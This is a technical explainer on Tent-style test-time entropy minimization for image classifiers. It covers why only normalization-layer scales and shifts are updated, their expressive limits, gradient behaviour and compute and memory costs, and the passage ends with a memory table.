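# Why test-time entropy minimization updates only the scale and shift of normalization layers

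## How test-time entropy minimization works and which parameters it may change

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, using the same inputs it has to make predictions for. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier does well on pictures that resemble its training pictures and worse on others, and adaptation tries to recover some of the lost accuracy. The best-known method, Tent, makes the network's predictions on the new pictures more confident. It changes only the scale and shift of each channel in the normalization layers, which make up under 1% of the network's weights. It could instead have changed anything from a few additive terms to the entire network.

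### The setting and its benchmarks

Suppose engineers train a classifier on clear-weather road photographs, and a car then uses it in fog. The right label for each picture has not changed, but contrast drops, colours wash out and the classifier makes more errors. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) between an input and its label stays the same. Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between a model's training data (the source) and the data it is used on (the target). It also covers a change in how often each class occurs, as when a hospital moves a diagnostic model to a region with far more disease.

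The usual ways of adapting a model to foggy pictures all need something that may be missing. Fine-tuning needs labels for the foggy pictures. Domain adaptation trains on clear and foggy pictures together, so it needs the original training set. Test-time training needs a network that was also taught a second task during its original training, such as guessing how far a picture has been turned, which it can then practise on unlabelled pictures. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) introduces a more restrictive setting, called fully test-time adaptation, in which only the trained model and the unlabelled test inputs are available. The paper gives practical reasons for studying this setting. A company may ship a model without its training data for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, a device may lack the computing power to process that data again, and the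 model may be too inaccurate to use without adaptation. The model must already perform its task, output probabilities and be differentiable, and most classifiers meet these conditions.

Researchers cannot produce conditions such as fog on demand, so they mostly measure progress on artificially corrupted images. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to the test images of standard datasets, giving 75 corrupted versions of each dataset. The types include sensor noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C each contain corrupted versions of 10,000 small images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes.

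Some corruptions in ImageNet-C are much harder than others, and the mean corruption error (mCE), unlike a plain average, adjusts for this. For each of the 15 corruption types, it divides the sum of the classifier's error rates over the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. Lower is better, and 100% means no better than AlexNet. Many papers report plain error or accuracy instead, sometimes over all severities and sometimes only at the worst one, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable. The Tent results on ImageNet-C below are plain errors averaged over severities.

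### Entropy in place of a label

Ordinary training compares each prediction with a label and changes the weights so as to reduce the mismatch. Without labels, something computable from the prediction alone has to take over. Tent uses the prediction entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the class probabilities p. Entropy is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. With two classes, the prediction (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum, and (0.99, 0.01) has one of 0.06. With 100 classes the maximum is log 100, about 4.6.

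Low entropy accompanies correct predictions often enough to be useful, but it doesn't guarantee them. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss, the usual measure of mismatch with the true labels. When they adapted the network to each of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, both quantities fell in most cases, although the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. A drop in entropy is therefore a fairly good sign that adaptation has helped, but the size of the drop is a poor guide to how much it helped.

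The derivative shows what minimizing entropy does to a prediction. Write z for the score of a class before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Then

∂H/∂z = −p (log p + H),

and a step that lowers entropy raises the score of every class whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the rest. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) the threshold is about 0.41, so the leading class gains and the other two lose. The step strengthens whatever the network already favours, right or wrong. Pseudo-labelling, an older relative of the method, does something similar by training on the model's own predicted classes as if they were true labels. In Tent's comparison it left an error of 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C, against 14.3% and 37.3% for entropy minimization.

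Minimizing entropy on a single picture is useless, because the optimizer can do it by giving the top class a probability of 1. Wang and colleagues therefore minimize the entropy of a whole batch over parameters that all the pictures share, so that no picture gets its own adjustment. This is only a partial protection, because a network that assigns every picture to the same class with full certainty also has zero entropy. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (2026), a paper on adapting models for smart glasses, identifies this constant prediction as a solution to which entropy minimization can collapse under severe distribution shift. In this literature, collapse means that predictions gather on a few classes and accuracy falls towards chance.

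### What the batch determines and what the gradient changes

An image network converts a picture into a stack of feature maps, or channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Between the layers that compute these patterns sit normalization layers, which keep the channels in a comparable range. A normalization layer works in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ

x′ = γx̄ + β

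Standardization subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. The affine transformation then multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β. The statistics μ and σ are computed from the data, while the affine parameters γ and β are weights learned by gradient descent, with one pair for each channel.

Normalization layers differ in which values they use to compute μ and σ. Batch normalization computes them for each channel over all positions in all the pictures in a batch. During training it also keeps a running average of them. The network normally uses this average after training, so that a prediction does not depend on the other pictures in the batch. Layer normalization computes μ and σ across the features of a single input. Group normalization also works within a single input, but it divides the channels into groups and standardizes each group separately. Of the three, only batch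 normalization stores statistics from the source data, and these can go out of date.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clear pictures, and fog lowers the mean to 1.2. Normalized with the stored statistics, an ordinary foggy value of 1.2 becomes −1.6, which was unusual in training and which the next layer will treat as unusual. With statistics from the foggy batch, it becomes 0. Replacing the statistics requires no gradient, and researchers treat it as a method in its own right. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) calls it BN-adapt and distinguishes it from Tent, which re-estimates the statistics and also updates γ and β by minimizing entropy.

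Much of the improvement comes from re-estimating the normalization statistics on test data, so a comparison between parameter sets has to treat the statistics the same way for each set, or it may attribute the improvement to the wrong component. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the unadapted network of Wang and colleagues had an error of 40.8%. Re-estimating the statistics alone reduced this to 17.3%, and adding entropy minimization over γ and β reduced it to 14.3%. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-100-C were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. On ImageNet-C, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent. The gradient updates therefore account for 3 to 6 points on these benchmarks, while the statistics account for more than 20 on the two CIFAR sets.

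### One step of Tent

Before the first batch arrives, the optimizer collects γ and β for every channel of every normalization layer, freezes the remaining weights and discards the source statistics. Wang and colleagues use batches of 64 images for ImageNet and 128 for the smaller datasets. For each batch, the optimizer repeats the following steps.

1. The batch passes forward through the network. Each normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ from the batch, standardizes its channels and applies the current γ and β. The class probabilities that come out at the end are the predictions for this batch.
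2. The method computes the entropy of each prediction and averages over the batch.
3. A backward pass gives the derivative of that average with respect to the affine parameters. By the chain rule, ∂H/∂β for a channel is the sum of ∂H/∂x′ over all pictures and positions, and ∂H/∂γ is the same sum with each term multiplied by x̄.
4. The optimizer takes a descent step with learning rate η: γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂H/∂β.

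(The diagram in *Tent* prints a plus sign in the last step, and Maharana and colleagues repeat it in their survey. Taken literally, that would raise the entropy.)

The updated γ and β take effect on the next batch, because the model has already made its predictions for the current one. Repeating the forward pass with the updated parameters would apply them to the current batch too, but Wang and colleagues leave this out by default to save computation. They use small learning rates of 0.00025 on ImageNet, with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, and 0.001 elsewhere, with the Adam optimizer.

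How long to keep an update is a separate choice. In online updating, the model carries each change into all later batches. In offline updating, it adapts to the whole test set before predicting. The CIFAR results above are offline, while the 44.0% on ImageNet-C is an online result. Episodic updating discards the changes and returns to the original model. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a strict version that resets the normalization parameters to their source values for every new scan.

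Other papers use "episodic" more loosely. In *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), an episode lasts for an entire corruption type, which on ImageNet-C means 50,000 pictures with one update each. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) also resets between corruptions on CIFAR-10-C and calls this episodic, but lets changes accumulate on ImageNet-C. A method that is stable in "episodic" tests may therefore have gone through anywhere from a handful to thousands of consecutive updates.

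Strict resetting suits Tent poorly in ordinary classification because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, minimizing entropy requires a batch of inputs. Segmentation is an exception because the network classifies every pixel, so one image provides many predictions. Wang and colleagues adapted a network from video-game street scenes to real ones and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions. The network scored 28.8% without adaptation, 35.8% with Tent over the whole target set, and 36.4% with ten iterations of Tent on a single image.

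### The reasons for the restriction, and its rivals

Earlier work that minimized entropy during training updated all the weights, and Wang and colleagues call the weights a natural choice at test time too. They decide against updating them because, once the source data are gone, the weights are the only remaining representation of those data, and changing them could make the model drift from its training. They add that the network is nonlinear and has very many weights, which makes optimizing them too sensitive and inefficient at test time. Scales and shifts, by contrast, are linear operations and few in number. They are also convenient because most networks already contain them. Earlier research had used similar channel-wise modulation to adapt one network to different tasks.

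These reasons are sensible but not conclusive. The source data also shaped γ and β, so Tent still overwrites part of the record of that data, and it discards the source statistics entirely. The argument about divergence is only that altering fewer weights does less damage. The argument from dimension does not favour normalization layers in particular, since any other 1% of the weights would be just as small a set. Only an experiment can decide between sets. Wang and colleagues ran a brief one, in which updating all weights never improved on the unadapted model, but in their closing discussion they still treat the choice of parameters as open. They write that more of the network could adapt if one could identify parameters that are both expressive and reliable, and that the answer may depend on the loss.

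Test-time entropy minimization may update every weight in the network. It can also update only the part that extracts features and leave the classifier head fixed, the head being the last linear layer, which turns features into class scores. Another option is to adapt only the head, as does T3A, a baseline in *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) that replaces the output layer with class prototypes and adjusts them during use. A bias-only update changes additive terms and leaves all multiplicative weights alone. *Test-time Ego-Exo-centric Adaptation for Action Anticipation* (2026) ran Tent on bias parameters in the prediction head because its model had no batch normalization. Other methods select particular layers or channels by some measure of importance. Still others freeze the original network and train small additions to it, such as adapters inserted between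 layers or prompts, which are learned vectors placed alongside the input.

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, review these options and recommend the smallest update that captures the expected shift. They acknowledge that partial updates may be insufficient when the shift is large, and that full updates are more flexible but use more memory and risk forgetting and collapse. This advice is reasonable, but it requires knowing in advance how large the shift will be, and nobody knows that in the fully test-time setting.

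### Current practice

Most researchers have continued to update only scale and shift. Hwang and colleagues describe entropy minimization over normalization parameters as the most common form of test-time adaptation. Jung, Kim and Lee (2026), in *MixTTA*, report that work after Tent has typically kept the same parameters and tried to improve sample selection or regularization, leaving the form of the transformation largely unexamined. They overstate this slightly by including every method they review, since one of those methods, MEMO, adapts all parameters according to Niu and colleagues.

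Updating only the scale and shift, γ and β, has also spread beyond the type of network for which Wang and colleagues first developed it. Maharana and colleagues call the adjustment of batch-normalization statistics the cornerstone of efficient test-time adaptation and state that vision transformers, which use layer normalization, do not benefit. Their statement applies only to the statistics, because layer normalization has no stored ones to replace, and updating γ and β can still help. When Jung and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer with layer normalization, average accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity rose from 31.6% to 51.2%, although accuracy on frost fell from 26.6% to 21.2%. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts driving models by updating only selected normalization scales and shifts, in transformers as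 well as in networks with batch normalization.

Some recent methods replace the entropy loss but still update only the normalization layers' scale and shift, γ and β. Hwang and colleagues use a loss that draws features towards fixed target points, one for each class, and test it on networks with batch, group or layer normalization. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* uses the ordinary supervised loss to adapt the same parameters for smart glasses. A host computer supplies the training data by corrupting stored, labelled pictures to imitate the conditions that the glasses encounter.

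## What a per-channel scale and shift can and cannot express

Every method that updates the same parameters as Tent, γ and β, can produce the same range of networks, whatever loss it uses to choose their values. This range follows from algebra, and experiments with labelled data show that it is wider than the small number of parameters suggests. It is harder to establish whether a gradient computed without labels finds the useful part of that range.

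### The effect on one channel

In a typical convolutional network, a ReLU follows the normalization layer. This function leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero, so a channel is active only where γx̄ + β is positive. For a positive γ, that means wherever

x̄ > −β/γ.

The shift moves this threshold, while the scale also determines how strong the channel is above it. Suppose the standardized values follow a bell curve. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the channel is active at half of all positions. Lowering β to −1 reduces this to 16%, and raising it to +1 increases it to 84%. If β stays at 0, doubling γ leaves the threshold in place and doubles the channel's influence on the next layer. A γ of 0 makes the channel constant, so it carries no information about the picture, and a negative γ makes it active where it was inactive before. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017)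 lists the same operations for a method that controls an image network entirely through scales and shifts.

Each channel's scale and shift are the same at every position in every picture of the batch. If fog hides only the top half of a photograph, the layer cannot amplify a channel there and leave the bottom half unchanged.

Replacing the normalization statistics is equivalent to changing the scale and shift. Let μₛ and σₛ be the stored mean and standard deviation, and μₜ and σₜ those of the test data. A layer that keeps the stored statistics gives exactly the same output as one that uses the test statistics if γ becomes γσₛ/σₜ and β becomes β + γ(μₛ − μₜ)/σₜ. In the earlier fog example, a shift of +1.6 is enough.

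In principle, gradient updates could therefore replace re-estimation, but in practice they do not. When Wang and colleagues kept the old statistics and updated only γ and β, errors rose, and sometimes the method did no better than re-estimation alone. Step size is a likely reason. The Adam optimizer moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, which was 0.001 in their CIFAR experiments. One pass over 10,000 test images in batches of 128 takes 79 steps, so β can move about 0.08, a twentieth of the distance needed in the fog example. Even if some values of γ and β would solve a problem, the updates may stop far short of them.

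### An equivalent change to the neighbouring weights

The affine transformation is easier to compare with a full-model update once it is written as a change to ordinary weights. Let x̄ now stand for the vector of all channels at one position, let β stand for the vector of shifts, and let Γ be the matrix with the scales on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the next layer has weights W and bias b, and no ReLU intervenes, then

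W(Γx̄ + β) + b = (WΓ)x̄ + (Wβ + b).

Multiplying W by Γ multiplies each column of W by a single factor. A column holds all the weights that connect one channel to the next layer, so changing that channel's γ rescales those weights together and keeps their proportions fixed. For example, if a channel enters two units of the next layer with weights 0.6 and −0.2, doubling γ gives 1.2 and −0.4, but no value of γ gives 0.6 and −0.4. Changing β is equivalent to changing the next layer's bias.

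For convolutions, the identity holds except near the edges of the feature map. Most networks pad each feature map with zeros before a convolution. This padding is added after the affine transformation, so it contains no β. The shift therefore contributes less at the border than in the interior, and a single bias cannot reproduce both amounts.

A ReLU between the two layers also breaks part of the identity. For positive γ,

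ReLU(γx̄ + β) = γ ReLU(x̄ + β/γ),

so the scale still passes into the outgoing weights, while the shift has to stay inside the ReLU as a threshold. It is also possible to fold the transformation backwards. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, distinguish networks that normalize before a layer's weights from networks that normalize after them. In the second kind, γ rescales a row of the preceding weight matrix, which holds all the weights that feed one channel, and β adds a bias. With the statistics held constant this version is exact, even at the borders and with a ReLU afterwards.

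Batch statistics remove one more degree of freedom. In a plain chain of layers, doubling every γ and β in one normalization layer doubles the input to the next, which then divides by a standard deviation twice as large, so its output stays the same. In the middle of such a network, the scales therefore matter only relative to one another.

### Why the scale cannot mix channels

Jung and colleagues write Tent's transformation in the same matrix form, y = Γx + β. Every entry of Γ off the diagonal is zero, so the output of a channel depends on that channel alone. This rules out some simple repairs. Suppose a corruption makes half of channel 1 leak into channel 2, so that the network receives x₂ + 0.5x₁ where it used to receive x₂. The remedy is to subtract half of channel 1 from channel 2:

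y₁ = x₁

y₂ = −0.5x₁ + (x₂ + 0.5x₁) = x₂

The coefficient −0.5 is an off-diagonal entry, which Tent cannot adjust. New statistics do not help either, because the layer computes them separately for each channel. In a layer with 512 channels, Tent adjusts 1,024 numbers, whereas a matrix that mixes the channels freely has 262,144 entries. Jung and colleagues call per-channel scaling "geometrically incapable" of correcting changes across channels. They observed such changes under image corruption and address them by adding a small mixing term.

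They are right about a single layer, but a network also contains frozen weights on either side of it, and these do mix channels. Leaving the ReLU aside, the combined effect of two weight matrices with a scale between them is

W₂ΓW₁ = γ₁M₁ + γ₂M₂ + … + γ_C M_C,

where C is the number of channels and M_j is column j of W₂ multiplied by row j of W₁. Each M_j is a fixed pattern of mixing left over from training, and γ_j determines how much of it enters the sum. Changing the scales therefore does change how the network as a whole combines its channels. With 512 channels throughout, however, there are 512 patterns to reweight and 262,144 entries in the product, so most conceivable corrections lie outside the reach of that layer's scales.

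### How far theory can stretch the diagonal

Giannou and colleagues prove that the restriction disappears if the network has enough channels. Their target is any fully connected ReLU network whose layers have d units. They take a second network with random, frozen weights and twice as many layers, whose layers alternate between d² and d units, and show that some choice of scales and shifts makes it compute exactly the same function as the target on all inputs of length at most 1. The construction handles one target layer, with weight matrix W*, at a time:

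1. Make the shifts of the wide layer so large that every ReLU receives a positive input. The ReLUs then have no effect.
2. Set the shifts of the following layer to subtract the constant that the first shifts introduced.
3. Solve W₂ΓW₁ = W* for the scales. This is a system of d² linear equations in d² unknowns.

The third step works because the patterns M_j from random matrices are linearly independent with probability 1, so the system has exactly one solution. For d = 2, the wide layer has four channels, whose scales reproduce the four entries of W*.

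For d = 100, imitating one layer of 10,000 weights takes 10,000 scales and 2 million frozen weights. The diagonal matrix thus becomes as expressive as a full matrix only when it has as many adjustable entries. Tent's networks are far narrower than this, with one scale per channel between layers of similar width. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance about ordinary networks, because exact control requires much more width than they have.

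Giannou and colleagues also show that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer, let depth replace width, so the random network can be as narrow as the target if it is about d times deeper. The result also holds, with high probability, when most of the random weights are zero. If W* has rank r, meaning it is a sum of only r patterns of the kind M_j, a width of about dr is enough. This low-rank case is the most suggestive for adaptation, because the correction needed for a corruption might have low rank. However, the theorem is about reconstructing an entire matrix from random ones, and a trained network is not random.

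The proof by Giannou and colleagues shows that suitable scales and shifts exist, but it involves no training, and they caution that gradient methods may not find them. They leave open what happens when someone modifies only the normalization layers of a trained network for a slightly different task, which is close to what Tent does. They also leave out convolutional networks, which Rebekka Burkholz took up in *Batch normalization is sufficient for universal function approximation in CNNs* (2024), cited in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026). Universal approximation also concerns only whether suitable parameters exist.

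### What labelled training achieves with scale and shift alone

Gradient descent finds useful settings of γ and β when it has labels. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only γ and β in residual networks (ResNets), a family of convolutional networks with skip connections. They froze all the other weights at their random starting values, so the patterns these networks detected were unrelated to the task, and all learning had to happen through scaling and shifting.

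On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, a 110-layer ResNet trained in this way reached 69.5% accuracy with 8,300 trainable parameters, 0.48% of the total. It reached 93.3% when all parameters were trained. More random channels raised accuracy, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. ImageNet was much harder. The correct class was among the network's five best guesses for 17% of pictures with 50 layers and 32% with 200 layers. Training the classifier head as well raised the best figure to 57%, whereas training the head alone in the 200-layer network gave 2.7%.

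Frankle and colleagues also tested whether training scales and shifts works better than training an equally small set of other weights. When they trained two randomly chosen weights per channel instead of γ and β, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 percentage points lower, and top-5 accuracy on ImageNet never exceeded 4%. Matching γ and β on CIFAR-10 took between 8 and 16 randomly chosen weights per channel. Adjusting a whole channel evidently improves accuracy more than adjusting a few of the weights that compute it, at least in a network of random features.

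The trained networks did this partly by switching channels off. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the scales were within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% after ordinary training. Setting these near-zero scales to exactly zero left accuracy unchanged. A quarter of the scales were negative. Across the networks, between 28% and 39% of the ReLU channels were inactive more than 99% of the time, compared with at most 10% after ordinary training.

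Tent is unlikely to work in the same way. Frankle and colleagues trained for a full schedule with the correct labels, which is enough to move a scale from its random starting point to zero or below. In their normally trained 110-layer network, γ averages 0.27. In Tent's CIFAR runs, a scale can move by about 0.08 per pass, which is enough to change the balance between such channels noticeably but not to switch most of them off. Tent also has a better starting point, because its channels already detect useful patterns and only their balance may need correcting.

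Perez and colleagues tested per-channel scales and shifts in a network with trained features. Their network, FiLM, answers questions about computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, such as how many small purple things a picture contains. A language network turns each question into scales and shifts for four blocks of 128 channels, and the question affects the processing of the picture only through these 1,024 numbers. On CLEVR, the benchmark for this task, FiLM answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Its error rate was about half that of the previous best method without additional supervision.

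Changing the scales and shifts let the same convolutions count objects, compare them or report their colours. It also influenced which parts of the picture the network's answer was based on, even though γ and β are the same at every position. Amplifying a channel that responds to purple objects produces large values where those objects are and small values elsewhere. A per-channel scale can therefore have local effects, provided that some channel already distinguishes the relevant places.

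FiLM, however, trains the convolutions and the language network together, using correct answers, so the convolutions learn features that respond well to modulation. Tent has to use the features that ordinary training produced. FiLM also computes new scales and shifts for each question, while Tent applies one set to the entire batch. Wang and colleagues cite FiLM's flexibility as a reason for choosing these parameters. That is a fair reason to expect that scales and shifts can express useful changes, but it doesn't show whether lowering entropy leads to those changes.

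### The direction in which entropy moves them

The earlier formula for the entropy gradient at the class scores follows from the chain rule. A change in the score z_k affects every probability: the derivative of p_j with respect to z_k is p_k(1 − p_k) when j = k and −p_j p_k otherwise. The derivative of H with respect to p_j is −(log p_j + 1). Multiplying and adding over all classes gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ p_j(log p_j + 1).

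Because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p_j log p_j is −H, the sum on the right equals 1 − H, and the expression reduces to

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H).

Backpropagation carries the gradient of H through the layers to each channel. Write g for ∂H/∂x′ at one position in one picture. Then ∂H/∂β is the sum of g over all positions and pictures, and ∂H/∂γ is the sum of gx̄, as in Tent. Positive and negative values of g cancel, so the shift changes only to the extent that g has the same sign at most positions. The change in the scale depends on whether g and x̄ rise and fall together.

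A network with one channel and two classes shows the difference. Its scores are z = (γx̄ + β, 0), with γ = 1 and β = 0 initially, and its inputs are two pictures with opposite values of x̄.

| x̄ | Probabilities | H | ∂H/∂γ | ∂H/∂β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.622, 0.378) | 0.663 | −0.059 | −0.118 |
| −0.5 | (0.378, 0.622) | 0.663 | −0.059 | +0.118 |

In a batch that contains one of each, the average gradient is −0.059 for γ and zero for β. With an exaggerated learning rate of 1, γ rises to 1.059 and β does not change. The probability of the favoured class rises from 0.622 to 0.629 for both pictures. Increasing γ further would make this network more confident but would never change a predicted class, because multiplying a score by a positive number cannot change its sign.

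If the batch instead has three pictures at 0.5 and one at −0.5, the gradient for γ is still −0.059, but the gradient for β is now −0.059 as well, so β rises to 0.059. The boundary between the classes moves from x̄ = 0 to about −0.055, and a picture at −0.03 switches to the class that the model already predicted for most of the batch. If the three pictures belong to the first class, the shift has adjusted the model to the class frequencies of that batch, which may not hold for the next one. If some of them are misclassified, the shift has reinforced the mistake.

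Batch normalization weakens this effect without removing it. It would centre the four values on zero, giving roughly 0.58 for the three pictures and −1.73 for the fourth. The gradient for β is then −0.044, so gradient descent still moves β towards the majority. The two-class gradient at the score equals −p(1 − p)z, where z is the first score and p its probability. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a prediction becomes more certain, so the fourth picture contributes less to the gradient than its distance from zero would suggest.

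In the same formula, the gradient is largest, and a prediction has the most influence, when the favoured class has a probability of about 0.82. The gradient falls to zero at a probability of 0.5 and approaches zero near certainty. A wrong prediction made with 80% confidence therefore moves the score more than four times as much as a correct one made with 55%.

### How adaptation reweights features

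With more than one channel, unequal growth of the scales can change a prediction. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, analyse this for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing its feature vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a dog". They consider two classes with text vectors t₀ and t₁, and a single normalization layer at the end of the image network. Its standardized features v pass through a scale w and a shift b, initially 1 and 0 for every feature. The importance of feature h is its share of the total scale:

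r_h = |w_h| / Σ |w_l|.

Before adaptation, each of the d features has importance 1/d. After one step of entropy minimization with learning rate η, and if the features are uncorrelated,

r_h = (1 + ηa_h) / (d + η Σ a_l), where a_h = (t₁ₕ − t₀ₕ)² M_h.

M_h is the average of p₀p₁v_h² over the batch. A feature gains importance if its a_h is above average and loses importance otherwise. The first factor in a_h is large when the two class descriptions differ strongly in that feature. The second factor, M_h, is large when the feature takes large values in pictures the model is undecided about.

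Suppose there are two features. The first separates the classes well, with a text difference of 2 and M = 0.2, so a is 0.8. The second mainly reflects the weather, with a text difference of 1 and M = 0.1, so a is 0.1. A step with η = 0.1 changes the scales to 1.08 and 1.01, and the share of the useful feature rises from 50% to 51.7%. Here entropy minimization improves the model without any label. If the batch mixes fog, snow and clear weather, the second feature may vary so much that M rises to 1.0. Its scale then grows to 1.10, and the share of the useful feature falls to 49.5%. Bao and colleagues also conclude that when a batch mixes several kinds of shift, adaptation can amplify features that reflect the kind of shift and are unrelated to the class.

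The theorem comes closest to explaining why adjusting γ without labels should help, but it covers only one step, one layer and two classes, with all scales starting at 1 and a learning rate too small to change any sign. Real networks start with unequal scales and adapt dozens of layers at once. Bao and colleagues interpret M as variance, but it is an average of squares about zero, so a feature with a large constant value also has a large M. They also leave out the shift. As in the one-channel example, its gradient is negligible only if the batch is balanced between the classes, which Tent does nothing to ensure.

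For each new image, Bao and colleagues' method, Ramen, retrieves similar earlier images in equal numbers from each predicted class, takes one step to reduce the entropy of its predictions on them, classifies the new image and then restores the original parameters. On CIFAR-10-C with all 15 corruptions mixed together, Ramen reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 66.9% for Tent and 61.3% without adaptation. Accuracy fell when Bao and colleagues removed either the similarity or the class balance. These results are consistent with the theorem's prediction that the scales of class-relevant features grow, but accuracy alone can't confirm it.

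### Whether adapted features return to normal

Wang and colleagues found that Tent does not make the features of a noisy picture resemble those of a clean one. They plotted features for CIFAR-100-C pictures with Gaussian noise alongside features for the same pictures without noise. Noise moved the features away from the clean ones, and re-estimating the statistics moved them part of the way back. Tent moved them further from the clean features and closer to those of an oracle, a network they had optimized with the true labels of the noisy pictures.

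The result suggests that Tent's new statistics bring each channel back to its usual range, while the entropy gradient adjusts the channels to distinguish classes despite the noise. This agrees with the algebra, since a diagonal correction often cannot restore the original features but may still strengthen the channels that remain informative. The evidence is thin because the plots cover one type of corruption, without numerical distances, on a benchmark where Tent was already known to lower the error. Features that resemble the oracle's overall may also lead to wrong predictions for individual images.

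Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adjustment suits the corruption or only the pictures used for it. They adapted the network on corrupted CIFAR-100 training pictures, without labels, and measured its error on the corrupted test pictures. The error was 34.2%, lower than the 37.3% from adapting on the test pictures themselves, because the training set is larger. With equal numbers of pictures, the two errors differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

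## What the restriction saves in computation and memory

Updating only the scales and shifts, rather than every weight, saves almost all the storage needed for a changed model, but only about a third of the arithmetic and about half of the working memory. The small number of these parameters, which Wang and colleagues offer as evidence of efficiency, is therefore a poor guide to the computation and working memory that adaptation requires.

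### The number of parameters

The standard ResNet-50, which Wang and colleagues use for ImageNet, has 53 normalization layers with 26,560 channels in total. Each channel has one scale and one shift, which gives 53,120 parameters, or 0.21% of the network's 25,557,032. The classifier head, which maps 2,048 features to 1,000 classes, has 2,049,000 parameters, about 8%. Nearly all the rest are convolution weights.

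*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), a large study of entropy minimization and pseudo-labelling, reports only 5.3k affine parameters for a ResNet-50. This figure appears to be a mistake, too low by a factor of ten.

At 32 bits per number, the scales and shifts take up 0.2 MB and the whole network 102 MB. This difference matters when undoing an adaptation or keeping several adapted versions. Resetting Tent requires a copy of the original γ and β, plus another 0.2 MB for the source statistics if the model must return exactly to its original state. Storage does shrink in proportion to the number of parameters saved, so an operator with a separately adapted model for each of 100 cameras would store about 21 MB of scales and shifts, compared with 10 GB for 100 complete networks.

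### Computing time

A convolution multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. A training step that updates W needs two more products of about the same size, one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer and one to obtain the gradient of the weights:

∂H/∂x = Wᵀ ∂H/∂y

∂H/∂W = (∂H/∂y) xᵀ

A full training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. Freezing the convolutions removes the computation of their weight gradients, which leaves about two. Prediction already requires one forward pass, so Tent adds the equivalent of one more, compared with two for a full-model update.

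Tent cannot avoid the other backward product, because the gradient has to reach the earliest layer that adapts. In ResNet-50 the first normalization layer directly follows the first convolution, so the backward pass runs through almost the entire network. Adapting only the head takes far less computation, even though the head has 39 times as many parameters as all the scales and shifts together. The gradient then stops at the last layer, which accounts for about 2 million of the roughly 4 billion multiplications in a forward pass. Wang and colleagues suggest shortening both the forward and backward passes by defining the loss on intermediate features instead of the final predictions.

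"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" reports that two domain adaptation methods need about 80 times as much computation as Tent on a digit-recognition task. Most of this difference comes from how much data the methods process, not from which parameters they update. The other two also train on the source set, which is about seven times as large as the target set, and they go through both sets ten times.

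*FoCTTA* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) timed several methods on one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, using a WideResNet-28 and batches of 32. One corruption type of CIFAR-10-C took an average of 5.6 seconds without adaptation, 33.2 seconds with Tent and 60.2 seconds with LAW, which updates all weights. Tent took almost six times as long as plain prediction, although the count of multiplications suggests only twice as long. Reading and writing activations probably explains part of the gap, since normalization layers do little arithmetic on each value they read or write.

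Tent took 45% less time than LAW. This is more than the predicted one-third reduction, but LAW's time also includes estimating which layers to adapt. CoTTA, another method that updates all weights, took 1,854 seconds, but it runs the network several times on each image, so its total time is a poor measure of how long a full-model update takes.

### Which activations have to stay in memory

During prediction, a network can discard a layer's input soon after using it, but in training it has to keep whatever the backward pass will need. In the table, g is the gradient of the entropy with respect to each operation's output.

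| Backward operation | Formula | Needed from the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of convolution weights | g xᵀ | The full input x |
| Gradient passed back through a convolution | Wᵀ g | Nothing beyond the weights |
| Gradient of a scale γ | Sum of g x̄ | The standardized values x̄ |
| Gradient of a shift β | Sum of g | Nothing |
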